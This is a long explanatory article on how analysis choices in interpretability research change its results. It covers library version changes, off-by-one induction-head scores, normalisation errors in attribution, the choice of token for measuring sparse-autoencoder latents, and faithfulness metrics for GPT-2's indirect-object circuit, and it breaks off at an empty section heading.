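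The release notes, as copied in *pypi transformers 4.54.0*, would not have helped much. They list six breaking changes, none of which concerns what a layer returns. They also mention a rewrite of how the library handles hidden states, but describe the functionality as unchanged. That may well be true for people who ask the library for its list of hidden states, as Tsatsos did, but the change affected those who intercept the layers directly.

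Removing every [0] isn't a safe fix either. nnsight is a library for reading and editing activations in Hugging Face models. In an older copy of its instructions on Ecosyste.ms, GPT-2's layers return a tuple. In the newer instructions on PyPI, a GPT-2 layer returns a plain tensor, but attention modules still return a tuple and need the [0].

### What automatic tests can catch

Dumas wrote nnterp, a wrapper around nnsight, to give the same parts the same names across model families. For example, `layers_output[5]` gives the activations whether the model's own code returns a tuple or a tensor. nnterp also runs tests whenever it loads a model, and Dumas reports that they caught the 4.54 change on the first day.

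One test checks that a layer's output has batch, token and activation dimensions, so it fails if a stray [0] has removed the batch dimension. Another checks that each token's attention probabilities sum to 1, which would expose code that reads attention scores before the model has turned them into probabilities. A third edits activations and checks that the model's output changes. This catches edits to a copy that the model never uses. Dumas also lists a test that skipping layers "preserve[s] causality", which presumably means that later tokens still don't affect earlier ones.

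These properties hold at every layer, so none of the tests can detect a wrong layer number. Layers 19 and 20 return the same shape, and an edit at either changes the output. The tests also can't show whether a paper's last-layer output is raw or normalised, since both have the right shape. nnterp takes that output from the layer itself, before the final normalisation, while the last entry in Hugging Face's list for a Llama model comes after it. Comparing the two libraries on one prompt would settle the numbering, since `layers_output[19]` should equal entry 20 of Hugging Face's list.

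The tests have gaps even in what they cover. nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing* explains that a model may transform its attention probabilities again after nnterp reads them. nnterp also warns users when nobody has run its tests on their versions of transformers and nnsight. The documentation suggests that a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly". That is reasonable for names and shapes, but Dumas describes the tests as sanity checks, and passing them is weak evidence that a study measured what the researchers intended.

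### An induction score one place off

Positions inside an attention matrix raise the same problem as layer numbers, and a researcher who is off by one position measures a different mechanism. An induction head, for example, is an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated sequence. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text and "Michael" appears again, an induction head attends from the new "Michael" to the old "Jordan", which helps the model predict "Jordan".

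The usual test takes a block of T random tokens and repeats it once, for 2T tokens in total. Number the positions from 0. The token at position q in the second copy is the same as the one at q − T, and the token that followed it the first time is at q − T + 1. If A[q, k] is the attention from position q to position k, a head's induction score is

score = average over q of A[q, q − T + 1]

With T = 4, the sequence could be A B C D A B C D. The second B is at position q = 5, counting from 0. An induction head attends from there to the first C, at position 2, which is three places back. A head that attends four places back, to the first B, is a duplicate-token head, which detects that the token has occurred before but not what followed it. Code that uses q − T in place of q − T + 1 gives high scores to duplicate-token heads and mislabels them as induction heads.

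A developer who reimplemented the score for GPT-2 small used the wrong offset in a first public release and claimed to have recovered all five published induction heads. With the offset corrected, the count was still five out of five. Those heads took the top five places, scoring between 0.81 and 0.93, and the next head scored 0.55. Attention from one position sums to 1, so a head that scores 0.93 at the right offset has at most about 0.07 left for the neighbouring token. Most of the model's 144 heads may have even less there, which would explain why the wrong offset gave the same count. The code's tests had passed because the developer had written them with the same wrong offset. The developer noticed the error only when trying to explain the formula in prose.

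TransformerLens uses the correct offset. With T = 50, its demonstration averages the attention paid 49 places back, and head 5 in layer 5 stands out, which was also the developer's top head after the correction. A smaller discrepancy is that the average includes one position too many. A diagonal 49 places below the main one in a 100 × 100 matrix has 51 entries and starts at position 49, the last token of the first copy, whereas according to a comment in the code it covers only the second copy, from position 50 onwards. Nothing has been repeated by position 49, and the extra entry records attention to the first token, where many heads attend by default. This can add up to 1/51, about 0.02, to any head's score. It wouldn't change which heads count as induction heads, but it would stop two otherwise correct implementations from matching to the second decimal place.

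### Attribution that skips a normalisation

Per-head attribution measures how much each attention head contributed to a chosen direction in the residual stream. The stream at a given layer is the embedding plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs (the units in each layer that process one token at a time) have added to it. A researcher projects each of these terms onto the direction. The projections should add up to the projection of the stream itself, so the ratio of their sum to that projection should be 1.

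When Reblitz-Richardson did this for a refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the result was 3.05. Llama and Qwen models normalise the input to each attention or MLP block and add the block's raw output to the stream. OLMo 2 and 3 normalise the output instead. If r is the sum of the raw outputs of all heads in a layer, an OLMo model adds

norm(r) = g ⊙ r, with g = γ / √(mean(r²) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Reblitz-Richardson's code had added up the raw outputs. For a fixed token g is the same for every head in the layer, so multiplying each head's output by g gives contributions that add up exactly. With this correction, and the equivalent one for the MLPs, the ratio was 0.9999.

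The gain must be computed from the combined output of all heads, because normalising each head separately would give parts that don't sum to the normalised total. Removing one head changes r and therefore the gain on all the others, so a head's corrected attribution need not match the effect of ablating it.

The gain varies between layers and dimensions, so dividing all the original figures by 3.05 would not have corrected them. The correction raised the MLPs' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384. Uneven gains can even reverse a ranking. Suppose head A writes 6 units along the direction in a layer whose gain is 1/6, and head B writes 3 units in a layer whose gain is 2/3. The raw outputs sum to 9, and A seems twice as important as B. The true contributions are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the raw total is three times the true total and B is the more important head.

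Reblitz-Richardson's original check accepted any ratio of at least 0.90. A lower bound makes sense if the expected mistake is omitting a component, which usually makes the sum too small, but a ratio of 3.05 passes it. The new check requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10, though it can still miss errors that don't change the sum, such as two heads with swapped labels. Anyone developing the code on Llama or Qwen would have got a ratio near 1 without any correction, and so would have had no reason to suspect a problem until they tried another architecture. Reblitz-Richardson observed the overshoot only on OLMo, within a single research programme, though the cause follows directly from where the model applies its normalisation.

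Differences in scale also affected an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson, which reported that a fragility measure differed between late and early layers by a factor of 7 to 15. Adjusting for the size of the activations at each layer reduced the factor to about 2. The raw measure was valid within one layer but not across layers. Reblitz-Richardson found the error by rereading the results after publication.

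### Processed and unprocessed weights

By default, TransformerLens changes a model's weights when it loads them. The predictions stay the same, but some internal quantities differ from those in Hugging Face's version of the model.

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation to give x̂, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. The next step is always a matrix multiplication, so the scale and shift can move into the matrix:

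W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = W′x̂ + b′, where W′ = W·diag(γ) and b′ = b + Wβ

This is called folding. The second change is centring, in which TransformerLens adjusts every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that its output has a mean of zero, since LayerNorm discards the mean of its input.

| Quantity in GPT-2 | After processing |
|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities and loss | Unchanged, apart from rounding |
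| Attention patterns | Unchanged, apart from rounding |
| Residual stream | Each vector loses its mean |
| Output of a LayerNorm | x̂, without the learned scale and shift |
| Matrices that read from the stream | Multiplied by γ |
| Matrices that write to the stream | Centred |
| Bias on the output scores | Appears, where the original has none |

Either version therefore works for comparing outputs or attention patterns. A study that reports the length of a weight vector, or the angle between a neuron's input weights and some direction, needs to specify the version, because γ stretches some dimensions more than others.

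The bias in the last row comes from the shift in the final LayerNorm. In the unprocessed model it is the product of that shift and the output matrix, and is not stored as a separate term. It favours common tokens, and it raises the logit of " John" relative to " Mary" by 1.30, which makes John 3.7 times as likely, all else equal. On TransformerLens's example prompt, where John is the right answer, the total logit difference between John and Mary is 4.28. Anyone who divides that difference among heads has to account for the 1.30 separately, and code that projects only the heads' outputs omits it with either set of weights.

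Centring in TransformerLens can change a probe's scores. Suppose somebody trains a probe on GPT-2 activations from Hugging Face and applies it, with its stored means and standard deviations, to activations from TransformerLens. If x̄ is the mean of the entries of the original activation, every score changes by −x̄·Σᵢ wᵢ/σᵢ. Since x̄ varies between examples, this can reorder the scores and change AUROC, unlike the missing constant in the first section. The scores stay the same if the sum is zero or if the user loads the model with centring switched off. There is no reason to centre Llama and Qwen activations, because these models' normalisation does not subtract the mean, so removing it from the stream would change what the model computes.

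## Sparse autoencoder latents measured at an unreported token

In the cases so far, a researcher's code or a software library determined which token a measurement used. When researchers test how much a sparse autoencoder's latent affects a model's output, the usual rule picks a token based on the autoencoder being tested. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, argues that researchers who compare two autoencoders by this rule often measure them at different tokens and then attribute the difference in results to the autoencoders. The paper is a single-author preprint on two Gemma models, and AI agents wrote and ran much of its analysis code.

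### Switching off one latent

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of directions:

h ≈ b + Σ a_f·d_f

Here b is a constant vector, d_f is the fixed direction that belongs to latent f, and a_f says how strongly that latent is active at the current token. A latent "fires" at a token if a_f is above zero there. To ablate latent f, Noël subtracts its contribution at one token and lets the model finish its computation:

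h′ = h − a_f·d_f

The ablation doesn't change the other latents' contributions or the part of h that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If the latent doesn't fire at a token, h′ equals h and the ablation has no effect, so the test is informative only at tokens where the latent fires.

Noël measures the effect as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the ablation:

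KL = Σ_v p(v)·log( p(v) / p′(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p is the token's original probability and p′ is its probability after the ablation. KL is zero if the probabilities don't change. If the model had only two possible next tokens and the ablation moved their probabilities from 80% and 20% to 50% each, KL would be 0.19.

### The token where a latent fires hardest

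A single latent can fire at many tokens. In Noël's evaluation text, the median latent in a released dictionary fired at 103. Noël says nearly all researchers measure a latent at the token where its activation is highest, a practice borrowed from neuroscience, where researchers characterise a neuron by the stimulus that drives it most.

Because a_f comes from the dictionary's own weights, the token used for measurement can differ between dictionaries. In an invented example, a latent exists in two dictionaries, A and B, and fires at two tokens. Its activations are 10 and 9 in A, and 9 and 10 in B. Ablating it changes the output by about 0.02 at the first token and 0.30 at the second, whichever dictionary supplies the direction. The usual rule picks the token with the highest activation, which is the first in A and the second in B. The latent therefore appears to matter fifteen times as much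 in B, although the two dictionaries agree closely at both tokens.

Noël checked how often this could happen using Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google released for its Gemma 2 models. Separately trained dictionaries have no common numbering, so Noël paired each latent with the one in the other dictionary whose direction was most similar, and kept a pair only if the choice was mutual. Six dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B give 15 comparisons. Within a comparison, the two members of a pair had the same top token between 30% and 48% of the time. (Noël writes that even the best comparison measures a latent elsewhere "three times in five", but 48% agreement leaves only about half.)

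Some of this disagreement is expected, because paired latents may not represent the same thing. The dictionaries differ in width, and a latent for a broad concept in a narrow dictionary can correspond to several more specific ones in a wide dictionary. Noël therefore broke two of the comparisons down by cosine similarity. For pairs with a cosine between 0.50 and 0.60, the top tokens matched in 11.2% and 10.5% of cases. For pairs above 0.90, whose directions are almost identical, they matched in 60.2% and 52.3%. Even these pairs can peak at different tokens, because a separate set of weights, the encoder, determines how strongly each latent fires. These comparisons are the paper's most solid evidence, since they don't depend on anything Noël trained.

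The choice of top token matters because the effect of an ablation varies widely between them. In one decomposition, covering 200 latents and six tokens per latent in each of six dictionaries, variation between tokens made up 67.4% of the total variance, more than latents and dictionaries together. Noël found that a token's position in the text, its activation strength and its rank among the six together explained 0.5% of this variation.

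### Six dictionaries from one starting point

To find out how much the choice of token contributes to disagreement between dictionaries, Noël needed a set of dictionaries in which latent 7, for example, is the same latent in each one. Ordinary training doesn't provide that. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed and found that dictionaries of 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k most active latents at each token, depended on the seed more than an older type did.

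Noël trained two sets of six TopK autoencoders, one on Gemma-2-2B and one on Gemma-3-1B, both at layer 12 of 26. All six in a set started from the same random weights, and each was trained on 12 million tokens. One was the standard version. Two kept their directions close to the random starting ones, to different degrees. The other three used a learning rate ten times lower, a k of 41 instead of 82, and a different order of the training text. Noël then sampled 240 latents that were active in all six dictionaries of a set.

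On an evaluation text of 384 sequences, two dictionaries had the same top token for an average of 13.9% of latents on Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% on Gemma-3-1B, across all pairs of dictionaries. Choosing each top token at random from the tokens where the latent fires would give 3.5% on Gemma-2-2B. Agreement on that model is about four times chance, but still too low for a published effect size, which should describe the same measurement every time.

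More evaluation text made the agreement worse:

| Sequences | Same top token, Gemma-2-2B | Same top token, Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

The decline occurs because a larger text contains more tokens at which a latent fires almost as strongly as at its peak, so small differences between dictionaries are more likely to change which token has the highest activation. A researcher might reasonably have expected the problem to shrink, since more data usually makes a measurement steadier.

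Latents with the same number in the six dictionaries may not be the same latent. Latent 7, for example, starts in the same direction in all six, but training moves it. In the standard dictionary, the median cosine between a latent's final and starting directions is 0.231. One of the restricted dictionaries keeps its latents at a cosine of about 0.9 with their starting directions. A typical latent in the standard dictionary can therefore have a cosine of at most 0.63 with its counterpart in that restricted dictionary, while Noël's main comparison of released dictionaries required at least 0.70. So some of the disagreement about top tokens may arise because training turned one latent into two different ones, a problem the Gemma Scope comparison doesn't have.

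### How much of the disagreement comes from the token

If latent 1 ranks above latent 2 in one dictionary and below it in another, statisticians call this an interaction between latent and dictionary. A reader would naturally take it to mean that the choice of dictionary changes which latents matter. Noël calculated the share of the variance in measured effects that the interaction accounts for, first with each dictionary measured at its own top tokens and then with all six measured at the same tokens. For each latent, Noël chose the common tokens where the weakest of its six activations was highest.

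| Model | Latents | Interaction, own tokens | Interaction, shared tokens | Coefficient, own tokens | Coefficient, shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.738 | 0.869 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% | 0.634 | 0.767 |

Both procedures use the same latents and the same number of tokens, so they differ only in where the latents are measured. Noël first ran the analysis only at own tokens and concluded that causal importance is not a property of a latent. Noël withdrew that claim because of the results at shared tokens.

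The last two columns contain the generalizability coefficient, which comes from a branch of statistics that asks how far a measurement depends on the circumstances in which someone took it:

Eρ² = v_a / (v_a + v_ab + v_e/n)

In this formula v_a is the variance between latents, v_ab is the interaction and v_e is the variance between tokens within one latent and dictionary. Noël calls n the number of dictionaries, but the formula fits a single dictionary measured at n tokens. Here the number of dictionaries and the number of tokens are both six. A coefficient near 1 means a ranking of latents from one dictionary would be similar in another.

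The coefficient Eρ² rises in both models, but as Noël points out, the rise isn't separate evidence, because the interaction v_ab is in the denominator and any procedure that lowers it raises Eρ². The published values for Gemma-2-2B imply that v_a is about 44% of the variance and v_e about 48%, if the overall difference between dictionaries is small. Setting v_ab alone to zero raises the coefficient from 0.738 to about 0.85, most of the way to 0.869.

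A more serious question is how Noël estimated the interaction. Noël reports using the method of moments. The textbook version removes overall differences between latents and between dictionaries, takes the variance that remains in the latents' average effects across dictionaries, and subtracts v_e/6. The subtraction is right when each dictionary has its own tokens, because averages over different tokens would differ somewhat by chance, but it removes too much when the dictionaries share tokens. A token at which ablation has a large effect in every dictionary increases v_e, but it moves all six averages together and so doesn't make them disagree.

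Suppose one latent's effects at its six shared tokens are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 in every dictionary. The averages are identical and v_e is 3.5, so the textbook formula gives 0 − 3.5/6, or −0.58. Noël sets negative estimates to zero, so real disagreement with a variance of 0.5 would also come out as zero.

The paper doesn't say whether Noël adjusted the formula for shared tokens. The decomposition has no separate term for tokens, and the estimates at shared tokens were negative with smaller evaluation texts. Both suggest that Noël made no adjustment. The coefficients in the table imply that v_e is roughly 47% of the variance at shared tokens on Gemma-2-2B and 57% on Gemma-3-1B. The formula could therefore subtract up to 8 percentage points too much on the first and 9.5 on the second. The reported falls are 7.6 and 9.5, so the formula alone could have produced most or all of the drop. Noël has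 published the code, so somebody could settle this quickly.

The practical advice is sound in either case. Measuring all dictionaries at the same tokens makes their results more alike, as long as some tokens give large effects in every dictionary. It is unclear how much the dictionaries still disagree after that, and the figures of 0.0% and 2.4% may be too low.

### Which latents and which shared tokens

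Latents can share tokens only if they fire at the same position in all six dictionaries. On the 384-sequence text, 55% of the sampled latents on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B did so at least once. The table includes only latents with at least six such tokens, which leaves 93 of the original 240 on Gemma-2-2B and 53 on Gemma-3-1B.

Noël replies that dropping the other latents works against the paper's claim, because the choice of token matters most for them. On Gemma-3-1B, the interaction at own tokens was 32.3% for latents that qualified only with the largest text and 10.6% for those that qualified with the smallest. This is a good argument about the size of the problem, but it doesn't show that sharing tokens would solve it for the latents left out, and sharing is impossible for a latent with no common token.

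The excluded latents may matter less to the model, though the evidence is indirect. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely each feature is to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed. Features that reappear carried most of the signal for reconstruction and prediction, while the others had weak individual effects and tended to respond to rare surface forms. The latents that entered Noël's analysis late also fire more rarely. But reappearing under a new seed is a different property from firing at the same token in six dictionaries with a common start.

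The changing set of latents also complicates the trend with text size. As the text grew, sharing tokens raised the coefficient by 0.082, 0.130 and then 0.186 on Gemma-2-2B, and by 0.046, 0.138 and then 0.362 on Gemma-3-1B. When Noël included only latents that qualified at all three sizes, the gains were 0.082, 0.110 and 0.110 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.046, 0.082 and 0.176 on Gemma-3-1B. Noël concludes only that the effect doesn't disappear with more text, and these results don't support a stronger conclusion.

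The rule for choosing shared tokens favours places where all six dictionaries fire strongly, so it avoids the tokens they disagree about most. Noël saw that this could make the result look better than it should, and wrote down a test before running it. The second rule collected every dictionary's own top tokens, discarded those where any dictionary did not fire, and ranked the rest by average activation. On Gemma-2-2B the interaction was again 0.0%. On Gemma-3-1B, based on 36 latents, it was 6.3%, compared with 2.4% under the first rule. The gain in the coefficient there was 0.037, with an interval from −0.046 to 0.171, so the true gain may be zero. Neither rule solves the estimation problem.

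Twelve million training tokens is also very few compared with the billions used to train Gemma Scope. The released dictionaries show that disagreement about top tokens survives training at full scale, but they can't show whether sharing tokens removes the interaction, because no released collection has a common initialisation. Noël writes that readers can test both claims on dictionaries they already have, but by the paper's later account they can test only the first.

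Nobody seems to have published a reply yet. The closest independent evidence is in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), which studies a different way of finding important latents in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models. It compares the change that a probe predicts from the last token of a prompt with the effect of actually ablating a latent. Ablation had a non-negligible effect in 548 cases. In 213 of these, the latent never fires at the last token, so the probe predicted no change. The paper acknowledges that this analysis was post hoc, and it did not test tokens where a latent fires hardest. But it shows, outside the Gemma family, that measuring at one token can miss latents that matter at other tokens.

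### Dividing by the size of the change

The ablation removes a vector of length a_f·‖d_f‖, so the intervention is larger for strongly active latents than for weakly active ones. Noël sorted latents by how often they fire and found a median length of 3.60 in the rarest tenth and 14.76 in the most frequent tenth.

Noël then compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary (40 latents) with 35 latents of similar frequency from an untrained random one, taking the trained-to-random ratio for every pair and reporting the median. With plain KL the median ratio was 0.683 (interval 0.459 to 0.961), so the trained latents appeared to matter less than random ones. When Noël divided each KL by the length of the vector removed, the ratio was 1.687 (interval 1.171 to 2.498). Both intervals exclude 1, so a paper could have reported either direction as statistically significant from the same latents and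 runs.

In a hypothetical example, a trained latent has a KL of 0.02 and a length of 2, and a random one has a KL of 0.03 and a length of 5. The random latent has the larger effect, but the trained one has the larger effect per unit of length (0.010 against 0.006). The change from 0.683 to 1.687 suggests that the ablations in the random dictionary were typically about two and a half times as large.

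Noël recommends reporting the divided figure. It isn't neutral either. KL is zero when nothing changes and can't go below zero, so for small changes it grows with the square of their size:

KL(s·u) ≈ ½·s²·uᵀFu

Here s is the length of the change, u is its direction and F is a matrix describing how sensitive the output probabilities are. Doubling s multiplies KL by four. Dividing by s leaves a number that still grows with s, so dividing by s² would be more natural for small ablations. If that relationship held in Noël's comparison, the ratio would rise again, to about 4. Real ablations may be too large for the approximation to hold, and Noël doesn't report how KL grows with s.

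Plain KL measures how much the latent contributes at its strength in the text, while KL per unit of length is closer to measuring how sensitive the model is to that direction. Researchers studying which latents shape the output might therefore use plain KL, and those looking for a steering vector might use KL per unit of length.

### A negative explained variance

Researchers commonly summarise how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations by the share of variance it explains:

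EV = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

The sums run over tokens, x is an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always returning the average gives 0. For one Gemma Scope dictionary, Noël got 0.863 without the start token and −3.5 with it.

The value becomes negative when the total squared error exceeds the total squared distance from the average. The start token can bring this about by itself, because its activation is often far longer than any other, and squaring exaggerates the difference. Take 99 ordinary tokens, each with a squared distance of 1 from the average and a squared error of 0.137, so that EV is 0.863. Now add a start token with a squared distance of 10,000. (The example ignores the small shift this causes in the average.)

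| Squared error at the start token | EV over all 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| Not included | 0.863 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 45,000 | −3.5 |

In the middle row, the dictionary reconstructs the start token no better than the average does. That error hides the good reconstruction of the other 99 tokens but does not make EV clearly negative. EV reaches −3.5 only if the reconstruction is much further from the activation than the average is.

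Noël reports that the cosine between the activation and its reconstruction is 0.44 at the start token, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. A cosine ignores length, so the low cosine doesn't explain the EV of −3.5 on its own. If the start token dominates the sums, as in the table, a cosine of 0.44 gives −3.5 only when the reconstruction is about 2.4 times as long as the activation. Noël doesn't state the formula for EV, so anyone trying to match the −3.5 would have to guess it. Some researchers calculate EV separately for each dimension and then average, which could give a very different figure from the same reconstructions.

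This error is easier to notice than most in the earlier sections because a negative explained variance (EV) looks wrong. With longer sequences or a less extreme start token, the same error could lower EV from 0.86 to 0.6, and the dictionary would just seem mediocre. Noël also says that the treatment of special tokens can reverse a real comparison, but the example concerns one dictionary's EV, and the only reversed comparison in the paper is about perturbation size.

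### What five papers report

Noël looked for these conventions in five papers that ablate single latents and report the size of the effect: Bricken and colleagues (2023), Marks and colleagues (2024), Templeton and colleagues (2024), *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), and *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026). AI agents read the papers, and Noël reports confirming each paper's method against the original. According to the audit, none of the papers states that it divides the effect by the size of the intervention. The only position the audit records is a single hand-picked token in Templeton and colleagues' case studies.

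Noël notes that the audit records what the papers report, and that their researchers may have controlled for things they didn't write up. But the entry for Cho and colleagues seems to misdescribe what they report. They do specify positions, averaging the effect of each ablation over all positions where the latent fires, in 4,096 sequences of 128 tokens. They also account for the size of the intervention, by comparing each latent with control latents whose average activation is within a factor of two of its own rather than by division. They find that the difference persists among the most weakly active latents. The audit's description is more accurate for *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which ablates latents "at a particular token index" and does not explain in that passage how the index was chosen.

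The audit supports the claim that researchers seldom report where they measure a latent, but it doesn't show that they measure where the latent fires hardest, as Noël's main argument requires. The only study that Noël identifies as following that rule is an earlier draft of the same paper. If researchers average over all firing positions, as Cho and colleagues do, the tokens included still depend on the dictionary. But one unusual token matters far less in an average over hundreds, so Noël's figures probably overstate the problem for studies that average this way.

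### A detector that finds fewer than half as many latents

Noël also tried to reimplement part of Cho and colleagues' work, in which they report how common "single-token" latents are. These latents respond to one word and its variants. Noël followed their specification at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about four times as much text as they appear to have used, and found a share of single-token latents only 0.41 to 0.44 times the published one. Noël calls the shortfall unexplained and does not extend it to Cho and colleagues' causal claims.

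The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which published share Noël used, because Cho and colleagues have two detectors. One looks at the 20 tokens that activate a latent most. It requires the highest activation to exceed the second by at least 30% of its own value, one word to fill at least 60% of the 20 places, and that word to be a complete one. The other uses no text at all and compares the latent's direction with the model's token embeddings. Their paper contains at least three figures that could serve as the reference:

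| Published figure for Gemma-2-2B | Detector | 0.41 to 0.44 times that figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47%, all layers | Top activating tokens, according to the text | 0.19% to 0.21% |
| 0.96%, layer 12 (158 latents) | Direction against embeddings | 0.39% to 0.42% |
| 0.79%, layer 12 (129 latents) | Direction against embeddings | 0.32% to 0.35% |

The last two rows give different counts for the same layer and, as far as the labels show, the same dictionary. Cho and colleagues don't explain the difference.

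Noël's remark about the amount of text suggests that Noël reimplemented the first detector, since text does not affect the second. But the published figures for layer 12 come from the second. If Noël compared one detector's output with the other's figure, a discrepancy of this size would be unsurprising. A share of 0.39% to 0.42% would also be close to the 0.47% for all layers. This is a guess, and Noël may have used the right figure and found a real discrepancy.

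Other conventions could also produce a gap this large. On GPT-2 Small, Cho and colleagues counted 364 single-token latents using the top 20 tokens in their original data. When they exported the data again and used the top 10, they counted 164, or 0.45 times as many. They note that the two exports aren't on a common scale, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the shorter list. Prevalence also depends on the choice of denominator. They report 1.48% for GPT-2 Small, which is the 364 latents from all twelve layers divided by the 24,576 latents in a single layer. Dividing by the latents in all twelve layers would give 0.12%.

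## Circuits for one GPT-2 task under different analysis choices

Noël ablated a single latent, which removes one small part of a model's computation. Researchers who study circuits usually ablate everything outside the circuit instead, then check whether what remains can still do the task. This involves many choices, and researchers can state them all, have good reasons for each, and still disagree about which parts of the model matter.

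### The task and its best-known circuit

The most studied circuit in a language model completes sentences about two people, like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) searched for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to do it. They scored the model by its logit difference, the raw score it gives to "Mary" minus the raw score it gives to "John". The average over 100,000 such sentences was 3.56. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

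Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads and works in three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. At the last token, a second group uses that signal to turn attention away from John. A third group then copies the name it attends to, now Mary, into the output. The circuit also includes backup heads, which took over the copying when Wang and colleagues disabled the whole third group, and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

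### What a faithfulness score depends on

A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model does. To test this, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and compare logit differences:

faithfulness = average of (c_Mary − c_John) / average of (m_Mary − m_John)

Here m is a score from the full model and c is the same score after the ablation. The circuit's average score differed from the model's average of 3.56 by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

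A circuit can have high faithfulness and still be incomplete. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. But when Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from this circuit and from the model, the circuit often failed while the model kept working.

The formula leaves several choices open, including whether to ablate nodes or edges. A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is the connection that carries its output to one later component. Ablating a node changes what it passes to every later component, while ablating an edge changes what it passes to only one.

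Another choice is what to replace an output with. Setting it to zero removes all the information in it. Wang and colleagues instead used the average output over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Averaging removes what varies between these sentences, such as the particular names, but keeps what they share, such as the information that a name should come next. Resampling uses the output from a single such sentence, which also removes the information about Mary but may add information about Nora.

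Researchers must also decide whether to treat each token position separately, since a head may belong to the circuit at one token but not another. They can also choose a different metric, such as the probability of the right answer or the share of sentences the circuit gets right.

### One published circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of analysis choices. They then varied these choices for the circuit above. Some of the numbers come from a LessWrong post of the same title.

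| Change from the original test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| None (nodes, average values, listed positions) | 87% |
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Higher, close to 150% |
| Resample instead of averaging | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ablate at every position instead of following the circuit's list | Lower |
| Use more sentences in the average | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the right answer second | Higher than for sentences that name it first |
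| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

The edge result is the hardest to reconcile with the original paper. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left many connections outside the circuit intact. A score of 150% means the isolated circuit favors Mary by a much larger margin than the full model does, so it must be missing something that normally reduces that margin. The 150% may not be directly comparable with the 87%, though, because it seems to come from a chart of per-sentence percentages, and the last row of the table shows that these run higher anyway.

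Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.75, or 91%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. A single sentence where the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate this second method, which the post calls more natural, and some sentences in this data scored over 10,000%. Dividing the averages becomes unstable only if the model's average logit difference is near zero, and GPT-2 small gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The original method, dividing the averages, therefore seems safer here, although it hides how badly the circuit matches the model on individual sentences.

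The number of sentences averaged was probably an accident. According to the post, averaging about four is enough to reproduce the 87%. The official open-source code divides the requested number of sentences among the templates, so a request for 60 sentences with 15 templates yields four per template. Wang and colleagues ran their experiments on a different codebase, and Miller and colleagues can only suspect that it contained the same lines.

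The direction of each of these effects can vary between circuits. For a circuit that completes Python documentation, following the listed positions lowered faithfulness instead of raising it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found that, on a copying task in five Pythia models, keeping every outgoing connection of a circuit's components instead of only the selected edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On the GPT-2 task, by contrast, being stricter about edges had raised the score.

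The ablation can even supply part of the answer. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added short sentences that mention Mary again, so both names occur at least twice. The three-step method should then fail because it works by discarding the repeated name.

| Times Mary appears | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
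|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit did better than the model because the ablation removed some of the input to the heads that detect repetition. These heads normally receive information from every token, but in the isolated circuit they receive it only from the second "John", since the original sentences required no other connection. They can't detect that Mary is repeated too, so the circuit still discards John. The circuit's score on the original sentences is a fairly high 0.895, which doesn't reveal this problem.

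### When the ablation decides what belongs in the circuit

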